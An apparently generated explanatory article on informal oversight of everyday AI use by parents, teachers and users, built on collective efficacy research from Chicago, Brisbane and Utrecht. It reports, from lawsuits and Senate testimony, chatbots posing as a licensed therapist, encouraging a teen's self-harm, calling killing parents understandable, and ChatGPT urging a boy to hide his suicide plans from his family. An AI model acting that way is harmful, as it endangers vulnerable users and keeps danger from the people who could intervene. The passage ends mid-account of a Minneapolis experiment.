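# Informal oversight of everyday AI use by families, schools and user communities

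## What informal oversight of AI is

Informal oversight of AI means noticing, questioning, correcting or reporting harmful AI behaviour or use without official power to do so. The people who do it are parents, teachers, pupils, friends and ordinary app users. They watch deployed AI, meaning systems the public already uses rather than those in development or testing. The hope that they can make AI safer draws on sociological research that found less violence in neighbourhoods whose residents trust one another and expect each other to step in. Few researchers have tested directly whether anything similar holds for AI.

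In an invented but ordinary case, a fifteen-year-old boy spends most nights talking to an AI companion, a chatbot used for friendship, romance or emotional support. His mother notices that he skips dinner and guards his phone, and his teacher notices that he falls asleep in the first lesson. A classmate has seen the screen and knows that the chatbot plays his girlfriend and that some of his messages are about wanting to die.

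The mother can ask questions, limit his screen time or take the phone away, but she cannot read conversations she does not know exist. The teacher can ring home or send him to a counsellor, but a pupil's tiredness does not suggest that a chatbot is involved. The classmate knows the most but has the least authority, and he may lose the friendship if he tells an adult. If the three of them talked, they would know most of what was happening, but they still could not change what the chatbot writes to the boy that night or to anyone else.

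Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, noticed that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, kept getting absorbed in his phone, and she asked him who he was talking to. He told her it was "just an AI bot", and she felt relieved, according to *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old’s suicide, mom’s lawsuit alleges* (Greenfield, 2024). She and Sewell's father also sent him to a therapist, and in February 2024 they took away his phone after he got into trouble at school. The family says neither the parents nor the therapist suspected the chatbot. Sewell died by suicide later that month, and Garcia learned the full extent of his relationship with the chatbot only afterwards, from the messages.

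Garcia sued the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle multiple lawsuits by families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). When a case settles, no court decides what caused the harm. The parents' accounts are therefore good evidence of what they saw and did, but weaker evidence that a chatbot caused a death.

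### Watching the user and watching the system

Informal oversight of AI is part of a wider practice that sociologists have long studied as informal social control, in which people without legal authority act to keep behaviour within agreed bounds, for example by speaking to a neighbour's child. Formal regulation consists of rules backed by law, with bodies that can demand information, carry out inspections, and impose fines or bans. A parent can ask a company for records, but a regulator or court can order the company to produce them. After her son's death, Garcia testified at a US Senate hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), that the company calls his last messages confidential trade secrets. Her lawyers have reviewed the messages, but she has not been allowed to see them.

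Parents and teachers have authority over a child, but none over the AI company or its product. People tend to mix up two things to oversee here. One is the person's use of AI, including how long they use it, at what hour, for what purpose, and who they would otherwise turn to. The other is the system's behaviour, including what it writes, to which users, and how it responds when somebody mentions suicide.

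A pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own is misusing a system that works as its makers intended, and a teacher can deal with that in an afternoon. But a chatbot that presents itself to a 14-year-old as a licensed psychotherapist, as Garcia testified one did to her son, is faulty however little he uses it.

People can examine an AI system without looking at any real child's habits. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology, described such a test to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Working with Stanford Medicine, his organisation set up accounts in the name of 14-year-olds and sent messages to Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp. Even when the messages contained obvious references to suicide, the assistant responded with appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. This result describes the assistant's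 own behaviour, which parents cannot change by supervising their children more closely.

Problems with how a child uses a chatbot and problems with the system itself need different remedies. Taking away a phone protects one child for as long as the phone is gone. Repairing the system protects every user, but only the company can do it. When people mistake a fault in the system for a fault in its use, the family bears the whole burden. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media. By her account, Character.AI's chatbot still encouraged him to injure himself and described killing his parents as an understandable response to the limits they had set. A parent who restricts a chatbot may have to compete with its influence on the child, much as a neighbour who scolds a truant may have to compete with the influence of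 the truant's friends.

### Collective efficacy

Collective efficacy is trust among the members of a group combined with a shared expectation that they will step in for the common good. This expectation can differ from what members actually do about a problem.

The term "collective efficacy" comes from psychology. Albert Bandura extended his work on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task, to groups. ASCD's *The Power of Collective Efficacy*, an article for school leaders, gives his 1997 definition as "a group's shared belief in its conjoint capability" to organise and carry out what a given result requires. That definition doesn't include trust or keeping people in line, so it could apply to a group such as an orchestra.

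The sociologist Robert Sampson and his colleagues brought the concept of collective efficacy to the study of crime with a 1995 survey of Chicago neighbourhoods. *Collective Efficacy Theory* (Sampson, 2006) describes the sociological version as a combination of social cohesion, chiefly working trust and mutual support, and shared expectations for control. It keeps Bandura's point that efficacy is always specific to a task. Residents may be good at keeping children off a street corner and poor at everything else. Similarly, a school's success with truancy does not show that it can handle chatbots.

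Sampson also says that neighbours don't need to be friends, as long as they trust each other enough to act and expect each other to do so. He remarks that most people, himself included, do not want to be close to their neighbours. This makes the theory more promising for AI than it first looks, because parents of children in the same class are often near-strangers but might still be able to rely on one another for a phone call.

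People can trust one another without being willing to act. The National Institute of Justice's *Collective Efficacy* (2016), from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, distinguishes cohesion, which is how residents think and feel about their neighbourhood, from efficacy, which is what they are willing to do for it. Its examples of efficacy are small acts such as asking questions of a stranger, shovelling an elderly neighbour's snow or going to a council meeting. The article describes a survey of more than 1,200 residents in eight Miami neighbourhoods, in which Craig Uchida and his team found that areas of high cohesion and high efficacy did not necessarily coincide. The survey covers only residents' perceptions of their streets in one American county, but it gives some reason to doubt that a parents' group will act merely because its members are friendly.

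In education research, the similar phrase "collective teacher efficacy" has a different meaning. *What do we mean by collective efficacy?*, from the SERP Institute, defines it as teachers' belief that the faculty as a group can educate students successfully. The term applies Bandura's idea to a school's teachers, and researchers focus on student achievement. ASCD reports research in which achievement rose as teachers' confidence in their teams grew. We can't infer from such results whether teachers would notice a harmful chatbot or expect a colleague to raise the alarm.

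### The hopeful claim

Xie and Cullen (2025), two researchers at University College Dublin, make the most direct argument for spreading oversight of AI through society in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*. They start from a gap in legal frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. These frameworks call for human oversight, but the usual examples are professional ones, such as a clinician approving an algorithm's diagnosis or an analyst authorising an automated transaction. Most people encounter AI in feeds, apps and public services, where nobody can supervise each decision. Xie and Cullen conclude that oversight has to work as a "distributed social capacity", with people in many roles able to recognise when a system has exceeded reasonable bounds.

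Informal oversight does not require everyone to have the same expertise. It would leave plenty of room for people without professional training in AI or auditing, who may still know a great deal about their own child, class or community. Xie and Cullen want schools, professional training and adult courses to build the capacity for this oversight. They expect this education to last longer and cost less than rules and audits, which need revising each time the technology changes.

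The diagnosis has some merit. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the Senate Judiciary Committee that most parents and teachers do not understand what chatbots are or how children interact with them. Garcia was relieved to hear "just an AI bot", and knowing a little more about chatbots might have changed her reaction. In an interview with Greenfield, Torney advised parents to treat such an answer as a chance to find out more.

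Xie and Cullen offer a framework but do not test it, so the claim about cost is still a conjecture. They say that their purpose is conceptual, that how the capacity develops still needs empirical study, and that tools to measure it are unfinished.

Their proposal also differs from the neighbourhood theory, although both use the word "efficacy". They would mostly teach individuals to pause, question and judge. They do mention shared responsibility, and they expect collective oversight to emerge from trained individuals. Sampson's research gives reason to doubt that this happens automatically. Even if a school taught every pupil to recognise a manipulative chatbot, pupils might still not expect their classmates to speak up about one.

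### What the neighbourhood theory takes for granted

Researchers developed the idea of collective efficacy to explain events on streets, and it depends on at least five features of street life that nobody had much reason to question.

The most basic condition for informal oversight is that other people can see the harm. In the Chicago survey, residents said what their neighbours would do about children skipping school on a corner, spraying graffiti or fighting in front of the house. Neighbours can see all of these, but they can't see a conversation with a chatbot. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reported the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, which left them with nothing to act on.

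The AI may also contribute to the concealment. Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he and Adam used to talk several nights a week, and that he had no idea his son was struggling. He later found in the chat logs that Adam had wanted to leave a sign of his plans for the family to find, so that someone would stop him, and that ChatGPT had urged him not to. Such cases raise the question of how much of a person's AI use others can see, and how much they should.

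A neighbourhood also has boundaries, and its residents are responsible for what happens inside them. In Chicago, these boundaries mattered more than the researchers had expected. Sampson reports that collective efficacy predicted how much violence took place in a neighbourhood, but not how much violence its young residents said they had committed anywhere in the city. He concludes that it may have little "staying power" once people leave the area. A teenager can use a chatbot on his phone wherever he goes, so it is unclear who is responsible for watching him. The users of a single app are scattered over many countries and are only loosely a group.

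Members must also agree on what counts as wrong. Nearly everyone on a street objects to a mugging, but parents have had far less time to settle whether a 14-year-old may have an AI girlfriend, or whether a chatbot may help with an essay plan. Members can also agree on the wrong standard. Sampson cites Mary Pattillo-McCoy's study of a Black middle-class community in Chicago, where close ties promoted cohesion but also fostered networks that made drug and gang crime harder to remove. A circle of devoted users could protect a harmful chatbot in much the same way. This leaves open who should set the standard, and what happens when the community's own standard is the problem.

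Stable membership also matters, because people have little reason to correct someone they will never meet again. Sampson attributes cohesion to repeated contact and the expectations it creates about the future. Home ownership and long residence help sustain that contact in a neighbourhood, but school classes break up, and members of an online forum can leave without anyone knowing their names. Sampson was hopeful that technology could help, and pointed to a Toronto community where residents with computer connections recognised three times as many of their neighbours as those without. Those residents already lived near each other, however, so the evidence does not show whether trust can form among users who share only a product.

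Finally, informal oversight needs someone whom the people watching can reach and correct. On a street, that is the child or, failing that, the child's parents. With AI, people may be able to correct the child but not the system. Users can find its faults together, a practice researchers call everyday algorithm auditing, but they then have to persuade a company to act. Even a nationally known organisation may not get far. Torney told the Senate Judiciary Committee that when Common Sense Media shared its test results with Meta, only the crisis communications team got in touch. He said the assistant was still producing dangerous material about self-harm the night before he testified. Can a complaint from people without power reach someone who can change the system, and what would oblige that person to do so?

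## How collective efficacy was measured in Chicago and what it predicted

Much of the evidence for collective efficacy goes back to a single survey. In 1995, interviewers visited 8,782 adults across Chicago and asked what their neighbours were like and what those neighbours would do if something went wrong. *Neighborhoods and Violent Crime* (Sampson, Raudenbush and Earls, 1997) compared the answers with the amount of violence in each neighbourhood.

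Sociologists had known for decades that violence is more common in neighbourhoods with concentrated disadvantage (poverty, unemployment and related hardships clustered in the same place) and in neighbourhoods where residents often move in and out. The researchers wanted to explain why. They proposed that hardship and turnover wear down residents' trust in one another and their readiness to step in, and that violence rises as a result.

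### The survey and its ten questions

The team merged Chicago's 847 census tracts into 343 neighbourhoods of about 8,000 people each, using railway lines, parks and motorways as a guide to the boundaries. According to the *PHDCN Resource Guide*, the project handbook from the data archive ICPSR, they picked nine blocks in most neighbourhoods and three homes in each block. They expected about 20 interviews from these 27 homes, after empty homes and refusals. In 80 neighbourhoods that the project also planned to follow over time, they aimed for 50 interviews.

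In five of the questions, residents rated how likely their neighbours were to step in. Four were about whether neighbours would do something about children skipping school on a street corner, do something about children spray-painting a building, scold a child who was disrespectful to an adult, or break up a fight in front of the house. The fifth was about whether residents would organise to save the nearest fire station if the city planned to close it.

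Five more items measured trust and cohesion. Residents said how strongly they agreed that the neighbourhood was close-knit, that people there would help their neighbours, and that people there could be trusted. Agreement with the other two statements, that people there did not get along and did not share the same values, lowered the score. PhenX Toolkit's *Neighborhood Collective Efficacy*, an entry in a library of standard research measures, gives the full wording.

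The questions on stepping in are about what a resident thinks others would do, not what she has done herself, and the situations they describe may never have arisen on her street. Sampson explains that people step in only when there is a problem, so an observer might see no interventions in a neighbourhood where informal control works well.

Neighbourhoods that scored high on trust also tended to score high on stepping in. The correlation between the two scales was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so the researchers combined them into one measure of collective efficacy. They counted "don't know" as the middle answer, which could distort the results of a survey about chatbots. Many parents may not know what other parents would do, and their school would get the same score as one whose parents had thought about it and were evenly split.

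### From single answers to a neighbourhood score

A resident's answer depends partly on the neighbourhood, partly on the resident, and partly on chance and the particular question. The researchers separated these influences with a three-level model. For question i, person j and neighbourhood k, in slightly simplified notation, the levels are:

- Answers within a person: Yᵢⱼₖ = πⱼₖ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼₖ
- People within a neighbourhood: πⱼₖ = ηₖ + dⱼₖ
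- Neighbourhoods within the city: ηₖ = γ + uₖ

Y is the answer and π is the person's overall view of the neighbourhood. The term a accounts for some questions attracting higher ratings than others, and e is the error in a single answer. The researchers wanted to know η, the neighbourhood's level of collective efficacy, and d is how far one resident's view departs from it. The city average is γ, and u is how far the neighbourhood is from it.

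The researchers also adjusted for 11 characteristics of the people they interviewed. Homeowners, older people and people of higher social status gave higher ratings, so a sample with many homeowners would otherwise have made a neighbourhood look better than it was.

Differences between neighbourhoods (u) made up 21% of the variation in residents' overall views, and differences between residents of the same neighbourhood (d) made up the rest. This 21% may sound too small to be useful, but individual differences largely cancel out in an average. If r is the share of variation between neighbourhoods and n is the number of respondents in each, the reliability of a neighbourhood's average is approximately:

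reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/n)

Reliability ranges from 0, when the differences between neighbourhood averages are all noise, to 1, when they all reflect real differences between neighbourhoods. With 20 respondents per neighbourhood, reliability is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.79/20), or about 0.84. With 50, it is about 0.93.

The published figures are slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.91, because this formula leaves out e, the error in answers to single questions. Shin and Raudenbush (2015), in *Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures*, give a formula for classroom observers that includes a separate term for this error. For the Chicago survey, their formula becomes r / (r + (1 − r)/n + s/(nm)), where m is the number of questions and s is the variance of the error in one answer, on the same scale as r. Setting s at 2.6 reproduces both published figures, so this error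 is enough to account for the gap.

The fuller formula also helps researchers decide whether to add questions or respondents. With 20 respondents, doubling the questionnaire from ten questions to 20 would raise the reliability only from 0.80 to about 0.82, while keeping the ten questions and doubling the respondents to 40 would raise it to about 0.89. Raudenbush, Martinez and colleagues (2011), in *Studying the Reliability of Group-Level Measures with Implications for Statistical Power*, describe earlier research on school climate that similarly found that extra questions help, but that adding teachers matters more when teachers at a school disagree. They also point out that a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, residents might agree closely about what their neighbours would do and all be wrong.

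### What went with less violence

The researchers measured violence in three ways. They asked residents how often fights with weapons, violent arguments between neighbours, gang fights, sexual assaults and robberies had happened locally in the past six months. They asked whether anyone in the resident's household had ever suffered violence in the neighbourhood. They also counted the homicides police recorded in 1995.

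The homicide count is especially useful because it comes from the police rather than the survey. A resident who likes her neighbours may rate them highly and also play down the fights on her street. That bias would make efficacy and reported violence look more closely linked than they are, but it could not affect the homicide count.

Neighbourhoods with higher collective efficacy had less violence on all three measures, even after the researchers allowed for disadvantage, immigration and residential stability. A two-standard-deviation rise in collective efficacy went with 39.7% fewer expected homicides and about 30% lower odds of violent victimization. Two standard deviations is a large difference, roughly the gap between a neighbourhood that scores higher than a sixth of the city's neighbourhoods and one that scores higher than five-sixths of them.

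Concentrated disadvantage, immigrant concentration and residential stability together explained about 70% of the variation in collective efficacy between neighbourhoods, and disadvantage had by far the strongest association. Communities that use AI may be just as unequal in their capacity to oversee it.

When the researchers added collective efficacy to their model, the association between disadvantage and the violence residents reported shrank by nearly 40%, and the association between disadvantage and victimization was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that disadvantage may lead to violence partly by weakening collective efficacy. But disadvantage was still strongly associated with homicide, so collective efficacy is at most part of the explanation.

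A less expected finding was that, among neighbourhoods with similar disadvantage and collective efficacy, those with greater residential stability had more homicides. The researchers interpreted this to mean that long residence does not benefit a neighbourhood unless it comes with collective efficacy.

### Other explanations for the link

Violence could reduce collective efficacy by making people afraid to step in, so the researchers controlled for the average homicide rate from 1988 to 1990. Neighbourhoods with more homicides in those years had lower collective efficacy in 1995, with a correlation of −0.55. With earlier homicides controlled for, higher efficacy still went with less violence on all three measures. Efficacy's coefficient for homicide fell by about a quarter, which would turn the 39.7% into roughly 32%.

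Sampson's 2006 review gives the reduction in homicide as 26%, citing the same page of the 1997 article. He mentions it just after discussing earlier violence, so he may have meant the reduction after controlling for earlier violence. The published coefficients do not give 26% with or without that control, so the 39.7% in the original article is safer to quote.

The researchers also tested whether friendship explained the result, since neighbours who know each other well might be both more trusting and less violent. They measured how many friends and relatives people had nearby, how many local organisations they took part in and what services the neighbourhood offered. All three correlated positively with collective efficacy, friendship and family ties most strongly (0.49). But when the researchers analysed everything together, along with earlier homicide, collective efficacy was by far the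 strongest predictor of a combined measure of violence. This suggests that friendships help mainly when they lead people to expect action from one another.

The researchers also repeated the analysis in the 125 neighbourhoods where more than three-quarters of residents were black, to check whether racial composition explained the link between collective efficacy and violence. Higher efficacy again went with less violence.

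These checks strengthen the finding, but Sampson, Raudenbush and Earls state that "causal effects were not proven". Their study was essentially cross-sectional, meaning it compared places at one time. Data on homicides from 1988 to 1990 cannot show whether, for example, a wave of robberies in 1994 frightened residents before they were interviewed. Neighbourhoods may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. The researchers add that they inferred informal control from residents' answers rather than observing it, and that they studied only one city. *Mobility Network-based Measurement of Local Collective Efficacy* reports that later studies found similar associations in cities around the world, though repeated associations do not establish causation.

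### Efficacy at one task is not efficacy at another

In line with Bandura's point about specific tasks, the 1997 article defines collective efficacy "relative to the tasks of supervising children and maintaining public order". Yet the researchers combined all the answers, including those about the fire station, into one score, so they could not show how far efficacy at one task carries over to another.

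Wickes, Hipp and colleagues (2013), in *Collective Efficacy as a Task Specific Process*, tested this with a survey of 4,093 residents in 148 neighbourhoods of Brisbane, Australia. They asked separately about controlling children, controlling violence and making political demands. A statistical model that treated all the answers as signs of one general efficacy fitted the data poorly, and a model with three separate kinds of efficacy fitted much better.

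People who reported one of the three kinds of efficacy still tended to report the others. Efficacy over children correlated at 0.81 with efficacy in making political demands and at 0.66 with efficacy over violence, and the latter two correlated at 0.62 with each other. Cohesion was less closely related to the three, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.62. The Chicago researchers found a higher correlation of 0.80 between trust and stepping in, but the figures are not directly comparable. The Chicago figure compares neighbourhood averages, in which individual disagreements largely cancel out, while the Brisbane correlations come from individuals' answers.

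More cohesive neighbourhoods in Brisbane had higher efficacy over children, but cohesion made no clear difference to efficacy over violence or political demands once Wickes and colleagues allowed for social ties and other characteristics. This matters for AI because overseeing a child's use is a different task from overseeing the system. Telling a pupil to put a chatbot away resembles scolding a truant, while getting a company to fix the chatbot is more like saving the fire station. The 0.81 is some reason to hope that a community good at the first task will also be good at the second. But residents can vote out the city officials responsible for a fire station, a power parents don't have over an AI company.

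### Asking the same questions about AI

*School Collective Efficacy and Bullying Behaviour*, a study in Stockholm, adapted the Chicago approach to schools by having teachers rate four statements. One was that adults would intervene, even outside the classroom, if pupils broke the rules. Another was that graffiti and vandalism were unusual at the school, which describes a result of good control rather than an expectation about it. Sampson criticises earlier crime research for a similar mistake, because a cause defined by its outcome cannot explain that outcome. A survey on AI should likewise not count "pupils here rarely misuse chatbots" as evidence of collective efficacy.

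In *Individual and Classroom Social-Cognitive Processes in Bullying*, pupils rated how well students and teachers could "work together to stop bullying". That question is properly tied to a task, but it is about what people can do, whereas the Chicago questions are about what they would do. The difference matters because teachers who are able to stop bullying may still leave it to somebody else.

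The following questions keep closer to the Chicago wording. They are illustrations only, and nobody has tested them:

- If a pupil told friends that a chatbot was encouraging him to hurt himself, how likely is it that one of them would tell an adult?
- If a parent found that an AI companion was sending sexual messages to a child in the class, how likely is it that the parent would warn the other families?
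- Suppose a homework app that the school recommends kept giving pupils dangerous advice. How likely is it that parents would organise to make the company fix it?

Pupils would be the right people to answer the first question and parents the other two. In all three, somebody has already discovered the harm, so the answers would show whether people expect each other to act, but not whether anyone would notice it.

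The reliability formula shows roughly how many parents a school would have to survey. Nobody knows r for collective efficacy about AI, but researchers have estimated similar shares for other school surveys. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* puts the practical upper limit at 0.04 for parents' and pupils' reports of pupils' social and emotional functioning. For pupils' ratings of school climate, the share can reach 0.1. A question about what other parents would do is closer to a rating of school climate, so 0.1 is a reasonable but optimistic guess for r.

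Trials normally calculate these shares from finished scores, which already contain the error in single answers. On that basis, Chicago's 21% becomes about 17%.

| Basis for the estimate | Share between groups | Respondents per group for reliability of 0.80 | Respondents per group for reliability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago neighbourhoods | 0.17 | 20 | 45 |
| School climate, upper end | 0.10 | 36 | 81 |
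| Pupils' social and emotional functioning, upper end | 0.04 | 96 | 216 |

The school figures are minimums, because they use the highest plausible shares. Even on the optimistic guess, a school would need 36 completed questionnaires to match the reliability of the smaller Chicago samples. At Chicago's response rate of three-quarters, it would have to approach 48 families. A single class with 25 replies would reach a reliability of only about 0.74. The formula is meant for samples from a much larger group, so it somewhat overstates how many replies a small school needs when nearly every parent answers.

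High reliability would not make the sample representative. Parents who already worry about chatbots may be the most likely to reply, and a hundred of them could give a consistent but misleading picture of the school. One parent's answers can't represent everyone's either. *A Collective Efficacy Intervention to Promote Community Resiliency*, a trial protocol, uses the Chicago scale as its main outcome but scores each participant separately. Such a score can show whether a programme changed someone's view of the neighbours, but measuring the neighbourhood requires answers from many people.

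With AI, r could also be close to zero, and then no realistic number of questionnaires would distinguish one school from another. That could mean parents everywhere are equally ready to act, or that parents at hardly any school have discussed the matter. The average answer and the number of parents who ticked "don't know" would help show which explanation is right.

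## Whether collective efficacy causes less harm and whether it can be built

The Chicago survey found less violence where residents trusted each other and expected each other to step in. For a school to protect its pupils by organising their parents, this collective efficacy would have to be the reason for the lower violence, and someone would have to know how to raise it. The evidence on both points comes from neighbourhoods rather than AI use, and it is much less encouraging than the 1997 article.

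### Repeating the Chicago analysis

Maxwell, Garner and Skogan (2011), in *Collective Efficacy and Criminal Behavior in Chicago, 1995-2004*, redid the original calculations from the archived survey. The archive held residents' answers but not their occupational status, the combined efficacy score or the census figures behind the neighbourhood measures. They worked out how the original team had combined the scales, found the census figures elsewhere, and used whether people had a job in place of occupational status. They still got the same main results for all three measures of violence.

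They then added police records of homicide and nine other types of crime from 1995 to 2004, and the results became less consistent. Most of the associations were in the expected direction, but fewer than half were statistically significant, and about a third were close to zero or in the opposite direction. Neighbourhoods with higher efficacy in 1995 consistently had fewer homicides and rapes, but efficacy had no consistent link with robbery or assault, and hardly any with property crime.

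Police only record assaults they hear about. Residents who trust one another may be more willing to call the police, which would make their neighbourhood look more violent than it is and hide a real benefit of efficacy. This would affect homicide figures less, because homicides are much harder to miss. But underreporting can't be the whole explanation, because victims often don't report rape either, and the link between efficacy and rape remained. Maxwell and colleagues leave open whether the limits they found are real or come from the measurements.

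They also found that homicide and rape fell more slowly over the ten years in the neighbourhoods with the highest efficacy. This may be largely because those neighbourhoods had fewer of these crimes to begin with, which left less room for a fall. Still, one would not expect this pattern if efficacy kept reducing violence year after year.

A 2001 study by Jeffrey Morenoff, Sampson and Raudenbush came closer to testing cause and effect by comparing efficacy in 1995 with homicides over the next few years. In all eight of their tests, there were fewer homicides where efficacy had been higher. But as Wickes and Hipp point out in *The Spatial and Temporal Dynamics of Neighborhood Informal Social Control and Crime* (2018), the killings of the early 1990s could already have lowered efficacy by 1995.

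### Following the same neighbourhoods over time

The Chicago researchers could not rule out that violence had frightened residents and lowered their efficacy. Suppose this is all that happened, and residents' readiness to step in has no effect on violence. Neighbourhood A has 20 assaults a year and neighbourhood B has five, because A has more bars. Both start with an efficacy score of 10 and lose one point for every five assaults. A survey a year later would show scores of 6 in A and 9 in B, and a researcher who had only that survey might well conclude that B's residents were keeping violence down.

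A longitudinal study, which follows the same places over time, can help to tell these explanations apart. The usual method is a cross-lagged model. It predicts both violence and efficacy at a second survey from the levels of both at the first. In simplified form, with V for violence, E for efficacy and D for disadvantage:

- V₂ = a + bV₁ + cE₁ + dD₁ + error
- E₂ = f + gE₁ + hV₁ + kD₁ + error

The coefficient c shows whether a neighbourhood with higher efficacy later had less violence than one that was equally violent and disadvantaged at first. If efficacy protects people, c should be negative. The coefficient h shows whether violence reduces efficacy. In the bars example, c would be zero and h would be negative.

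Steenbeek and Hipp (2011), in *A Longitudinal Test of Social Disorganization Theory*, applied such a model to 74 neighbourhoods in the Dutch city of Utrecht, using more than 37,000 replies to surveys held every two years from 1996 to 2006. Their outcome was disorder, which ranged from graffiti and dog mess to threatening behaviour. When they treated all the data as if it came from a single moment, they found the familiar pattern of less disorder where people were more cohesive and felt more responsible for the neighbourhood. In the cross-lagged model, neither cohesion, nor feelings of responsibility, nor what residents had done significantly affected later disorder. But disorder reduced the share of residents who felt responsible and led more people to move out.

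That looks a lot like the example of the bars, but the test was hard for the theory to pass. The same neighbourhoods stayed disorderly throughout, with correlations above 0.9 between one survey and the next. Once the model accounted for earlier disorder, little change was left for anything else to explain, and Steenbeek and Hipp acknowledge that this made real effects harder to detect.

For violence, the closest follow-up to the Chicago study comes from Brisbane. Hipp and Wickes (2017), in *Violence in Urban Neighborhoods*, combined police records with surveys of 148 neighbourhoods in 2007, 2010 and 2012 that asked the same questions as the Chicago study. Because nobody knows how quickly efficacy should work, they tested three versions of the model, in which it took effect within weeks or months, after about two years, or after five years. None of them showed higher efficacy leading to less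 violence, and in the two versions with shorter delays, higher efficacy was associated with significantly more violence.

The shortest version needs an extra assumption, because surveys held years apart cannot directly measure what happens within weeks. Hipp and Wickes used a neighbourhood's earlier efficacy to predict its present efficacy, and assumed that the earlier level affected present violence only through its present efficacy. That assumption is open to doubt, but the two-year and five-year versions don't depend on it. Brisbane also doesn't seem to be an unusual city, since an earlier study there, which looked at a single point in time, found the same link as in Chicago.

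Violence did not significantly lower later efficacy in Brisbane either, so the example of the bars does not fit. Disadvantage is a better candidate explanation for the link between low efficacy and high violence. In the two-year version, a neighbourhood one standard deviation more disadvantaged than another later had efficacy about 0.21 standard deviations lower and violence about 0.24 standard deviations higher. If disadvantage both weakens efficacy and increases violence, a survey taken at one moment will find low efficacy and high violence in the same places, even if neither affects the other.

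Efficacy may still reduce violence indirectly. Over five years, Brisbane neighbourhoods with higher efficacy became less disadvantaged than would otherwise be expected, and less disadvantage was followed by less violence. Hipp and Wickes suspect that this is because efficacy affects who moves in and out. If so, it makes a neighbourhood safer by keeping better-off residents there rather than by getting people to break up fights. A parents' group worried about chatbots could not expect to benefit in the same way.

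At least one longitudinal result is positive. Hipp and Steenbeek (2016), in *Types of crime and types of mechanisms*, divided Utrecht into 317 neighbourhoods and followed them from 1996 to 2002. Neighbourhoods with more cohesion had less violence two years later, and neighbourhoods where residents perceived more violence had less cohesion two years later. So both explanations may be partly right, that cohesion reduces violence and that violence reduces cohesion. This finding is about cohesion, though, and does not show that expecting others to step in makes any difference.

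### From expecting action to taking it

The theory assumes that people are more likely to act when they expect each other to act. For AI, this may be the theory's most important step, because expecting other parents to speak up about a dangerous app protects nobody until one of them does.

Wickes and Hipp went back to the Brisbane surveys to test this step. They separated three things that researchers often treat as one. Social ties meant doing favours for neighbours, visiting them and asking their advice. They measured expectations with the five Chicago questions about stepping in. Action meant having attended a meeting, signed a petition or worked with neighbours on a local problem in the past 12 months.

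Where residents had taken more action, expectations of neighbours and social ties were both higher at the next survey. Neighbourhoods with higher expectations did not go on to take more action. People may learn what to expect of their neighbours by watching them act.

None of the three did much to reduce crime. Action was followed by somewhat less violence, but the result fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Wickes and Hipp report the link between expectations and later violence as not significant in their results but as positive in their discussion. Neither description suggests that expectations protected against violence. The main exception was drug crime, which was lower where expectations had been higher. But it was higher where social ties had been stronger, as Pattillo-McCoy's Chicago study would suggest. When Wickes and Hipp assumed that the effects were immediate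 instead of taking two years, the benefits for violence and drug crime both weakened.

The Dutch residents also did much less than their sense of responsibility might suggest. In the average Utrecht neighbourhood, 84% to 90% of people, depending on the year, said they felt partly responsible for keeping it safe and pleasant to live in, but only about 22% to 33% had done anything about it in the past year. Even in the most disorderly neighbourhoods, more than two-thirds of those who felt responsible had taken no action. Neighbourhoods where more people felt responsible did not later have more people taking action, although more cohesive neighbourhoods did.

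In *Neighborhood social ties and shared expectations for informal social control*, Wickes, Hipp and colleagues (2017) asked Brisbane residents about 2,614 serious problems they had actually faced. They concluded that people do not always need social ties or shared expectations to act. Some will go to a neighbour or the authorities regardless of what they think others would do.

High expectations could even discourage action. Steenbeek and Hipp, borrowing from research on public goods, argue that everybody benefits when someone deals with a troublemaker, but that person bears the whole burden. A resident who is sure that others will step in can sensibly stay indoors, and if everybody reasons this way, nobody steps in. Likewise, a mother who feels certain that another parent has already warned the school about a chatbot has less reason to do so herself.

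A weakness of these studies is that they did not measure expectations and action for the same task. Four of the five Chicago questions are about misbehaving children or a fight in the street, while the Brisbane panel counted meetings, petitions and joint projects. Somebody who would readily tell off a neighbour's child may never sign a petition. The Utrecht survey measured whether people felt responsible themselves, not what they expected of others. Wickes and Hipp admit that they could not measure subtler responses such as criticism, gossip or withdrawing support from someone who breaks the rules. The theory is mainly about actions like having a quiet word with a neighbour's child, and these panels provide little evidence about them.

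Sampson points out that informal control is hard to observe where it works well, which could explain the missing action. Teenagers who know that the neighbours will object may never spray the wall. The Utrecht results partly fit this, because residents took more action after disorder had been high. But if expectations worked mainly by deterring people, they should still have lowered later violence in Brisbane, and they didn't.

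His distinction between the lasting effects of efficacy and its effects in a particular situation may help here. If trust built up over decades has already made one neighbourhood safer than another, a five-year study that adjusts for earlier violence will remove much of that benefit from its results. The objection is fair, but a theory whose effects take decades to appear is hard to test and is little use to a school that wants to make its current pupils safer.

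### Trying to build it

An experiment avoids many of these problems. If researchers choose at random which places get a programme, the choice can't depend on earlier violence or disadvantage.

Even very violent streets may have some collective efficacy to build on. *It's Not as Bad as People Think the Place Is* (2024), from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes a study of more than 300 of Baltimore's worst streets for violence or drug crime. Residents had strong ties with their neighbours and exercised what the researchers call meaningful levels of informal control.

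The most direct attempt to build efficacy took place in Brooklyn Park, a suburb of Minneapolis. In *Assets Coming Together (ACT) at Crime Hot Spots*, Weisburd, Gill and colleagues (2018) identified 42 hot spots, which were single streets, small clusters of streets or apartment complexes with a lot of crime. They grouped similar places together and randomly assigned half of them to the programme, while the other half received ordinary policing.

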